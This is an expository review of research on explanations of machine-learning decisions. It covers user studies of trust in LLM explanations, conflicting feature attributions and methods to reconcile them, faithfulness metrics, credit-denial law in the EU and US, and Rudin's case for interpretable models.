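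Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, kept to a single prediction and varied the arguments about it. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed each of them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The problems were hard enough that most participants could not check the answers themselves, and each correct judgement earned them 25 cents. The table shows how often each group of 25 accepted the answers:

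| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' table of results, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Reasoning traces, the text a model generates before it answers, widened it as much as two-sided arguments did. These results do not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted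 answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

People did accept wrong answers least often with the two-sided arguments, at a rate 11 points below that for the one-sided argument. But each rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference has a standard error of at least 7 points and could easily be due to chance. The result is in the same direction as Reingold and colleagues' and adds only a little support to it. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

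In the study's clearest pattern, participants accepted 87% of answers when they called the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they did not. They accepted about 84% of the wrong answers that came with a helpful trace and about 22% of those that came with an unhelpful one, as calculated from the other published percentages. Their judgements were also less accurate with the traces they found helpful (56% against 67%). These results do not prove that helpful traces misled participants, because they rated each trace after judging the answer and may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer.

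Participants' ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. When asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. But the traces came from the runs that produced the answers, while a different model wrote the arguments afterwards, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct.

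### Explanations that change

People may also see conflicting explanations one at a time. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) studied this with Mechanical Turk workers who made a series of decisions with an AI's help. Halfway through, the researchers updated the model. Its recommendations stayed the same for everyone, but its new explanations closely resembled the old ones for some participants and hardly resembled them at all for others. In one experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. In another, they predicted which borrowers would default.

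Participants noticed the changes in explanations in both experiments, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often participants followed the model's recommendations. Stated trust did change in the loan experiment, depending on how well the new explanations fitted common knowledge about borrowers. Part of this effect came from people's beliefs about whether the model had become more accurate. If a bank retrained its model and the model gave new reasons, stated trust could therefore rise or fall depending on whether those reasons sounded sensible, even if the model's decisions stayed the same.

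This is the best evidence that inconsistency over time need not reduce reliance, but failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. People can expect an updated model to give new reasons, so they might react more strongly if one model gave two different lists of reasons on the same day.

*How do I fool you?* (2019) tested a related case, in which different people see different explanations of the same black box. The researchers warned the 41 participants, all domain experts, that the explanations showed only correlations. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Two of the three explanations led people to trust a model that experts found untrustworthy when they saw how it worked. People who see only one explanation have no conflict to alert them, so this misplaced trust would persist unless someone compared the explanations.

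Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied agents whose behaviour changes. Their 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each round, the system proposed a new policy that matched the corrections better. Three groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. The first group watched them on the board they had just corrected, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group received only a notice that the agent had changed.

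The choice of board mattered most when the new policy was worse on average over 18 test boards. People who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board (p = 0.0002). Those who saw the familiar board therefore accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. The two groups were almost equally satisfied with the demonstrations (4.90 and 4.98), so satisfaction would not have revealed which demonstration worked better.

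At the end, participants chose whether to play for their bonus themselves or let the agent play. In the group that had seen the largest differences, those who chose the agent had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). No other group showed this sign of calibrated reliance.

These demonstrations show what the policies do but not why, so the study doesn't directly test conflicting attributions. It does show that people can make good use of a well-chosen conflict. Choosing one was easy here because the system could score both policies on every board, but such a system could simply report which policy is better. The method would be more valuable if it worked without the scores, for example by finding states where the policies act differently and letting people judge for themselves.

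### When explanations help people catch errors

Most experiments on trust involve a single explanation, and their results vary with the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report three such experiments, all with university students, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the first, 27 students worked on visual puzzles that required them to infer the missing panel of a pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after they saw the explanation.

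The other two experiments compared different kinds of support, with 20 students in each group and an AI that was right on six of ten problems. One used the visual puzzles again and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The table gives the share of the AI's right answers that students accepted and their rate of recovery from its errors, meaning that they rejected a wrong answer and found the correct one:

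| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
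| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students recovered from the AI's errors less than half as often with a fluent explanation as with probabilities. The difference across all the groups with AI help was not significant (p = .055), so the evidence that explanations hide errors is weaker than this gap suggests. The answers and explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the answers and probabilities came from a small network trained on such puzzles, so the two AIs' mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. Students who failed to recover had not necessarily accepted the AI's answer, since each puzzle had eight options and they could reject the AI's choice and still pick a wrong one.

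The LSAT results show that fluent explanations don't always mislead. Students accepted right answers and recovered from wrong ones most often when the explanations came from ChatGPT-5. They were also more accurate than the AI alone (72.5% against 60%), which no other group managed. Recovery differed significantly between groups (p < .001), although Cohen and colleagues give exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error. This matters little because the advantage in accuracy is so large. Even so, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

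Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit problems posed in words because the reader can compare each step with the text of the question. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT, where ChatGPT-5 often assigned probabilities near 100% to wrong answers. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so they cannot show which of these reasons is right.

Other work supports the first reason. Reingold and colleagues separate explanations that people can verify from those that merely argue for a prediction. They cite maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance. An explanation of a maze can show the path, which anyone can trace to see whether it reaches the exit. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with an AI and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased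 appropriate switching by 12%. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports that visual explanations could lead to better-founded trust and better decisions about which mushrooms were safe to pick, perhaps because people could compare the pictures with the mushroom.

Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check. If an explanation attributes a 25-point drop in an applicant's score to debt, nothing in her application can confirm or refute that. This may be why Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, found that such explanations had no significant effect on people's accuracy or their agreement with the model. The explanations did make the task less tiring.

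### Feeling that one understands

People might at least notice when an explanation is unfaithful, and trust it less. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this by controlling how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley. A heat map marked the stretch the AI had supposedly used. For one group, it covered all of the stretch the AI actually used, and for the others it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of it. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 new lines.

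Participants predicted 69.0% of decisions correctly with fully correct heat maps, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, and accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%. These averages combine two kinds of participant. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of decisions correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody predicted more than 75% correctly.

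The share of participants who felt they understood the AI fell much less. With fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, where most people were close to guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings were related to actual performance only when the heat maps were fully correct. A person who sees one unfaithful explanation may therefore not notice that anything is wrong, and a second explanation that contradicts it could alert them. Baer and colleagues did not test that, and they deliberately used an artificial task so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

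Explanations can also increase reliance without making people better at predicting the model. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. Each person saw importance scores, a counterfactual with one exact value for each feature, a counterfactual with a range of values, or no explanation. People who saw ranges made better estimates than those without an explanation, and later chose more often to let the AI estimate in their place (p < 0.01). But they were no better than the other groups at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house.

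Participants relied on the AI more when they saw ranges than when they saw no explanation. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the data don't support Röber and colleagues' claim that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations. The extra reliance probably helped participants, who tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. This extra reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, and every group then chose the AI more than half the time.

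### Deserved and undeserved trust

One claim about conflicting explanations is that they destroy trust that a model deserves. Ganesh and colleagues write that conflicting attributions can undermine trust, for example by confusing clinicians who use AI for diagnosis. They present this as a likely consequence, which is plausible, but report no experiment with clinicians. The opposing claim is that visible disagreement is useful because it lowers trust that a model does not deserve.

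There is little direct evidence on either claim. Reingold and colleagues' experiment supports part of each, since people followed fewer wrong predictions and, if accuracy held steady, fewer right ones too. Wang and Yin's result counts against the first claim, at least for reliance after an update. None of these experiments showed people two methods' explanations of the same decision and then measured whether they followed the model when it was right. Participants in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* saw such pairs, but they chose between the explanations and did not judge the prediction.

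Contradictions may also often have little effect on reliance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI agreed with what they already thought. In those cases, they could easily miss a contradiction. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a study of 327 people, the system's accuracy affected trust more than the faithfulness of its explanations did. According to *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), Dzindolet and colleagues found that people lost trust in an automated system after seeing it make errors, unless they had an explanation of why it might err. Those explanations raised trust and reliance even when this was unwarranted.

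The second claim seems right for one kind of disagreement. If two good models make opposite predictions about an applicant, at least one is wrong, so a loan officer has a reason to look more closely at the case. But she will then decide better only if she can judge such cases better than the model, and showing her the disagreement can't ensure that.

A disagreement between LIME and SHAP about one model is much weaker evidence against its prediction. In the earlier loan example, two methods gave the applicant's debt opposite signs and both were correct. This would be a bad reason for an officer to trust the score less, although she might reasonably read the explanations more carefully. Experiments that measure only how much people trust "the AI" cannot distinguish lower trust in the score from greater caution about the explanations.

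The refused applicant needs to know whether to repay all, part or none of her debt, not whether to accept a prediction. None of these experiments put participants in her position. A fairly simple experiment could do so by giving people two conflicting lists of reasons, letting them change the application, and recording how often the model then approves it.

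## Attempts to reconcile conflicting explanations, and who chooses

If two methods give different reasons for a bank's decision to reject an applicant, the bank can try to reconcile them before it writes to her. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, all of which make explanations agree more often. But the applicant benefits only if the agreed explanation also describes the bank's model accurately and answers her question.

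### Merging several methods

The most direct remedy is to run several methods and combine the results. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) turns each method's attributions for a decision into a ranking of the features. It defines a method's confidence as its average agreement with the other methods. The final explanation is an average of the rankings, with more weight given to methods with higher confidence.

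Suppose methods A and B agree with each other at 0.9 and with method C at 0.2. A and B then each have a confidence of 0.55, and C has 0.2. If A and B rank debt first and C ranks it third, debt's average rank is 1.67 without weighting and 1.31 with it. Weighting moves the result towards the majority, but C may be the only method that answers the applicant's question. A and B may also agree only because they compute nearly the same thing, as the gradient and SmoothGrad do, so the result depends on which methods the bank includes. If every method shares a weakness, as with the transfers between an applicant's accounts, AGREE would return the same misleading reason with high confidence.

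Pirie and colleagues tested the merged rankings on eight datasets by using them as feature weights in a predictor that judges each case by its five most similar cases. With explanations of single decisions, their weighting matched or beat plain averaging on seven datasets. With global explanations, it was no better than plain averaging. This test favours weights that help predict the outcome, and these may differ from the weights that describe the model. If a bank's model relied on a useless feature by mistake, a faithful explanation would give that feature a large weight, and the predictor would do worse.

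### Finding regions where methods agree

Herbinger and colleagues try to remove two causes of disagreement with their method, GRANITE. One is masking, the choice of what replaces an unknown feature, which is also how marginal and conditional SHAP differ. The other is how a method credits an interaction, an effect that features produce only in combination. Some methods credit a feature only with what it does alone, some credit it with everything that would be lost without it, and Shapley values give it a share of each interaction it takes part in.

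A model might include the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ averages zero and $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For a case with both features at 1, the three approaches give $x_1$ contributions of 0, 3 and 1.5, respectively. But if the comparison covers only cases where $x_2$ is 1, the term becomes $3x_1$, and all three approaches give 3.

GRANITE uses a decision tree to look for such regions. It takes two kinds of explanation, repeatedly splits the data to reduce the difference between them as much as possible, and recalculates both within each region. On records of hourly bicycle rentals, a single split reduced disagreement about interactions in individual predictions to between 26% and 30% of its original level. Three levels of splits, which allow up to eight regions, reduced it to 3% or 4%. Disagreement about masking fell to between 11% and 16%. One useful split separated working days,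 when the model predicted most rentals at rush hour, from other days, when it predicted most in the afternoon.

This agreement is genuine, because the different quantities the methods measure are nearly equal within a region. But those quantities may not answer the applicant's question. In the example above, SHAP originally gave $x_2$ a contribution of 1.5. Within the region, it gives $x_2$ a contribution of zero, because every case there has the same value of $x_2$. If $x_2$ stood for credit history, the bank would have to tell the applicant that it had compared her only with people whose credit history matched hers, or she would conclude that credit history didn't matter.

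Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that effects that change smoothly may require many regions. Their framework also covers only methods that mask features, which excludes the gradient. It would not resolve the conflict over debt in the earlier loan example, which came from the curve of a single feature.

### Keeping only what every good model supports

AGREE and GRANITE both take the model as given. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, address conflicts between equally accurate models. The user supplies a type of model, a tolerance for error and an explanation method, and the procedure keeps a statement about a decision only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set. For features whose attributions have the same sign in all of those models, feature $i$ ranks no higher than feature $j$ if

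$$|\phi_i(h, x)| \le |\phi_j(h, x)| \quad \text{for every good model } h.$$

The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking. In one demonstration, the true formula treated two features identically, but four of five neural networks ranked the second above the first. Averaging the networks gave the same ranking. Laberge and colleagues leave the two unranked, and report only that both matter more than a third feature.

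A Rashomon set can contain infinitely many models, but for some types it is possible to check them all at once. In an additive model fitted by least squares, each attribution is a weighted sum of the model's coefficients, $a^\top w$. If $w^*$ are the best coefficients and $\epsilon$ is the extra squared error allowed, the attribution ranges over

$$a^\top w^* \pm \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big\lVert A^{-1/2} a \big\rVert,$$

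where the matrix $A$ records how the model's terms vary together in the data. If the range includes zero, the good models disagree about the sign and the procedure drops the feature. This happened with the cheapest house in a dataset of sale prices. The best model counted the lack of a garage against it, but other good models did not. They all agreed that its poor quality rating lowered the predicted price.

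Laberge and colleagues also compared a 22-year-old Black man with a COMPAS risk score of 6 and a 54-year-old white man with a score of 3. They did not have the COMPAS model, so they fitted their own models to its scores. The best one attributed part of the gap to race. When they included models with up to 2% higher loss, race had the opposite effect in some of them, so they could no longer say that race contributed to the gap. Age remained the most important feature. They caution that their models can't establish how COMPAS works, because they use seven features and COMPAS uses 137.

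This caution suits someone who wants to learn about the world, but it can hide the truth about a particular model. If the bank's own model used race, it would not matter to the person refused a loan that other good models don't. The bank could also remove an unwelcome statement by raising the tolerance, since fewer statements hold across a larger set of models. Averaging SHAP values over retrained models has the same problem.

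### Training a model so that its explanations match

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model itself. They train a neural network to predict accurately and, at the same time, to make the gradient and Integrated Gradients agree. If $\ell$ is the prediction error, and $r$ and $r_s$ are the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the two methods' attributions, training minimises

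$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell \;-\; \lambda\,\big[\mu\, r_s + (1-\mu)\, r\big].$$

The paper prints a plus sign before the correlations, presumably by mistake, since this would reward disagreement. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ divides the weight between the two correlations.

On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not use, it rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

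Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the methods had become uninformative by adding random features to the data and counting how often these ranked among the top five. For LIME on one dataset, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1%. The explanations still distinguished real features from random ones, but this does not show that they ranked the real features correctly.

The remedy can legitimately reduce disagreement by making the model's output more nearly linear between the baseline and the input, because the slope at the input is then close to the average slope along the way. The trained networks did become more nearly linear, but networks that a standard technique had made similarly linear showed almost no gain in agreement.

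The loan example suggests why. Under the linear model $g = x_1 + 2x_2$, the gradient for the applicant who owes 3,000 is 1 for debt and 2 for income, while Integrated Gradients gives 3 for debt and 2 for income, so the methods still disagree about which feature ranks first. Training for agreement may therefore also push the model towards coefficients that make the two rankings match, even though matching rankings have nothing to do with who repays a loan.

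### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

It might seem better to score the conflicting explanations for faithfulness and keep the best. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether this works. The researchers, from the American bank Capital One, explained models on five tabular datasets using two versions of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, with four choices of baseline for each. They then ranked the explanations by three measures:

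- Prediction gap alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the prediction changes.
- Ablation alters features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance compares the overall pattern of a set of explanations with the patterns from other methods, and favours the set that is most like the rest.

The rankings showed little consensus. Barr and colleagues also ran a test using a logistic regression, for which the correct explanations were known, and assigned a growing share of those explanations to the wrong cases. Only the ablation score worsened steadily as that share grew. This result favours the ablation score, but the test used only one artificial dataset and a linear model. The bottleneck distance has the same weakness as AGREE, since it will probably pick a poor explanation if most of the candidates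 are poor.

Even a single measure can produce conflicting results. On a dataset of spam emails, prediction gap rated one baseline best when it altered up to 11 features, a second when it altered 12 to 41, and a third when it altered more. With the same method of altering features, it also rated random numbers above one of the real explanations.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that measures of faithfulness conflict because they test different claims. Two common measures are sufficiency, which tests whether the features an explanation names are enough on their own to preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether removing those features changes it.

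Suppose a model starts every applicant at a 10% probability of refusal. A missed payment or a bankruptcy adds 40 percentage points, but having both adds no more than having one. High debt adds 30. An applicant with all three has an 80% probability of refusal. One explanation names her missed payment and another names her debt. The first scores higher on sufficiency, because keeping only the missed payment gives a probability of 50%, while keeping only the debt gives 40%. The second scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing the debt lowers the probability from 80% to 50%. Removing the missed payment leaves it at 80%, since the bankruptcy remains.

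Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing measures of faithfulness differ in which altered inputs they compare, what they count as a good result and how they combine the results. They conclude that the choice of measure should depend on what people will use the explanation for. This seems right, but it means that people can't use a faithfulness score to avoid deciding which question the explanation should answer.

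Explanations written by language models have the same problem. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), two tests of faithfulness disagreed on 48% of explanations for a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four models. Two unrelated tests that each passed half of the explanations would disagree on 50%.

### When the bank explains its own refusal

A bank that must choose which question an explanation will answer also has an interest in the answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, where the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. For example, a refused applicant may want to challenge the decision, while the bank would prefer an explanation that she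 can't challenge.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank can choose among many defensible explanations, so it doesn't need to lie. It chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the reference data. With a common type of black-box model trained on the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression.

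The choice of reference data may give the bank the most useful freedom in explaining a refusal. Suppose its model gives women lower scores. If the bank compares a refused woman with all applicants, SHAP can show that her sex counted against her. If the bank compares her only with other women, her sex gets an attribution of zero, because everyone in the reference data is also a woman. The bank could defend this choice by saying that it had compared her with similar people.

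An outside examiner could detect this by changing the applicant's recorded sex and running the model again. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough access to check an explanation should ignore it and test the model directly. That is good advice for a regulator investigating discrimination, but an applicant who has only a letter from the bank can't follow it.

They also argue, too strongly, that the bank's freedom is impossible to remove because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. For a fixed model, comparison and output to explain, a question such as "would repaying 1,000 have led to approval?" has one correct answer. A regulator could require banks to fix the method, settings and reference data before any applications arrive. A bank could still choose a procedure that suited it overall, or a model with convenient explanations, but it could no longer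 choose a different explanation for each applicant.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the Court of Justice would have to settle what this phrase meant. The Court gave an answer on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, which involved the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

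The Court ruled that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets the requirement. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

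The ruling does not specify what should happen when two accurate explanations differ. It emphasizes what the company actually did, which seems to exclude explanations based on a consensus of models the company never used. But a company that explains how different data would have changed the result may still have many such changes to choose from.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It does not specify an explanation method or mention conflicting explanations. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, when the decision is based on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk, such as one used for scoring individuals' credit. Under the Act as adopted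 in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, on which the article depends, to as late as December 2027.

American law is more specific about credit. Shanklin and colleagues describe the rules as of June 2026. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit a principal reason. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance confirming that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms, and a 2026 rule narrowed other parts of Regulation B, but the duties remain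 in place.

The official interpretation comes closest to addressing conflicting explanations, because it allows more than one method. It gives two examples. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These can produce different reasons. Suppose the earlier loan model has a pass mark of 7, and the applicant who owes 3,000 and earns 1,000 more than average scores 5:

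| | Points for debt | Points for income |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 3 | 2 |
| Average of people who just passed | 3.2 | 4 |
| Average of all applicants | 3.5 | 0 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 2 points short on income and 0.2 short on debt, so the letter would list income first. Compared with all applicants, she falls short only on debt, so the letter would list debt. Both letters would follow an official example, but the second would mislead her if she wanted to know how to get approved. Changing her debt alone would not be enough, because her score peaks at 6 when she repays 1,000.

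Shanklin and colleagues also examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given in a denial letter. It uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the score of an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the letter is supposed to explain why the applicant fell short. The procedure allows such a profile, but the published example uses a much stronger one.

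Even with a suitable profile, the rules do not determine how to treat interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, she would see no reason in the letter to check it.

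If the bank named the factors whose correction helps most, that would solve this case but fail in another. When either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the letter. The bank could avoid both failures by testing combinations of changes as well as single ones, but none of these rules expressly requires that.

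## The argument for replacing explained black boxes with readable models

The bank would have fewer explanations to reconcile if people could read its model directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable-by-design models, which are simple enough to read. The argument, which she published in a journal in 2019, runs roughly as follows:

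1. An explanation that is simpler than a black box must differ from it for some inputs. If it matched everywhere, it would be a readable model with the same predictions, and nobody would need the black box.
2. People who rely on the explanation cannot tell where it is wrong.
3. Wrong explanations can do serious harm in decisions about loans, bail or medical treatment.
4. For tabular data with meaningful features, a readable model can often predict as well as a black box.
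5. Such decisions should therefore use a readable model whenever an equally accurate one exists.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy. If a readable model predicts equally well, the bank loses little by using it, even if explanations of the black box are fairly good. If the readable model is less accurate, the bank has to weigh the extra mistakes against the harm from misleading explanations, so how misleading they are matters a good deal.

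### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

Rudin's reasoning applies best when the explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. She considers one that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. She argues that because a tenth of its explanations are wrong, nobody can trust them or, by extension, the black box.

But the bank has both models, so it can see when they give an applicant different outcomes and withhold the explanation. It cannot see the errors that occur when the two models reach the same outcome for different reasons. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, an imitation that used race could reproduce many of the predictions and wrongly suggest that the model had judged people by race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made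 this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in its own model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. An agreement rate of 90% therefore doesn't measure how many explanations give the right reasons.

An approximation can still be useful if people know its limits. For the earlier loan applicant who owes 3,000, the gradient's estimate is that every 100 she repays will add 0.2 points to her score. If she repays $r$ thousand, this estimate overstates her gain by $r^2$ points, which is 0.25 for a repayment of 500 but 9 for the whole debt. The bank could reasonably give her the estimate for repayments up to 500. With a black box, the bank would have to find that limit by querying the model around her case. Knowing the average error over all applicants would not be enough, because imitations tend to be less accurate near the decision boundary (Afroogh,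 Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*). Applicants who narrowly fail are near that boundary, and they may have the most use for an explanation.

Other explanations describe the model without approximating it. "Repaying 1,000 would raise your score by 1 point" is true of the loan model, and an exactly computed Shapley value has no approximation error. Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" is too strong for these cases, but she separately objects to incomplete explanations, and these are incomplete. In one of her examples, a photograph of a Siberian husky produces nearly the same saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The map may correctly show where the network responds, but it does not explain why the network chose one label over the other. She would rather call many such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

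Rudin also doubts that counterfactual explanations are enough. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that it would have approved her with 5,000 less debt and 50% more savings, or with a job paying 500 more a week. Only she can judge which is easier, and she may have to try before she knows. This is a good objection to a letter that names a single change, but it has less force if the bank lets her test her own changes on the model.

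Even Rudin accepts that explanations can help people find faults. She describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in the images and described the equipment, not the patient. She writes that a readable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation of a deep network detailed enough to be faithful will overwhelm its users, while one simple enough to understand will misrepresent the network. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI's advice, accompanied by explanations, lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. This dilemma applies to explaining a network's whole computation, but not to every question about the network, since the sentence about repaying 1,000 is both short and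 true.

Afroogh and colleagues also differ from Rudin in their main remedy. They support readable models where these perform adequately, but for complex systems they want experts to verify and certify the outputs. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Verification could well have caught the bias in the diagnostic AI, but it would do less for the refused applicant. Tests can show that the bank's model predicts defaults well overall, but they would not alert her that someone had entered her debt incorrectly.

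### A rule list, a scoring system and an additive model

Rudin presents a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
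3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for rule 1, but rule 2 applies, so the model predicts arrest and the remaining rules don't matter. The explanation for this prediction is that he is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences. He can also work out that the prediction would have been different if he had one fewer prior offence or were 24.

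Because the list is readable, its weaknesses are easy to find. Among 19-year-olds with no record, it predicts arrest for men but not for women. For a woman with three prior offences, it predicts no arrest at 20 but predicts arrest once she turns 21. A court might object to either result, and it could find both without an expert.

CORELS searches for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of the } n \text{ training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f.$$

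If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for these data in under a minute.

According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this result does not show that the list would match the best machine learning model. Rudin believes COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. To compare readable models with complex ones, she relies on other studies of reoffending, which found that readable and standard methods were about equally accurate.

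Short models also reduce the risk of clerical errors. If people mistype 1% of entries, as Rudin supposes, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form that records only age, sex and prior offences.

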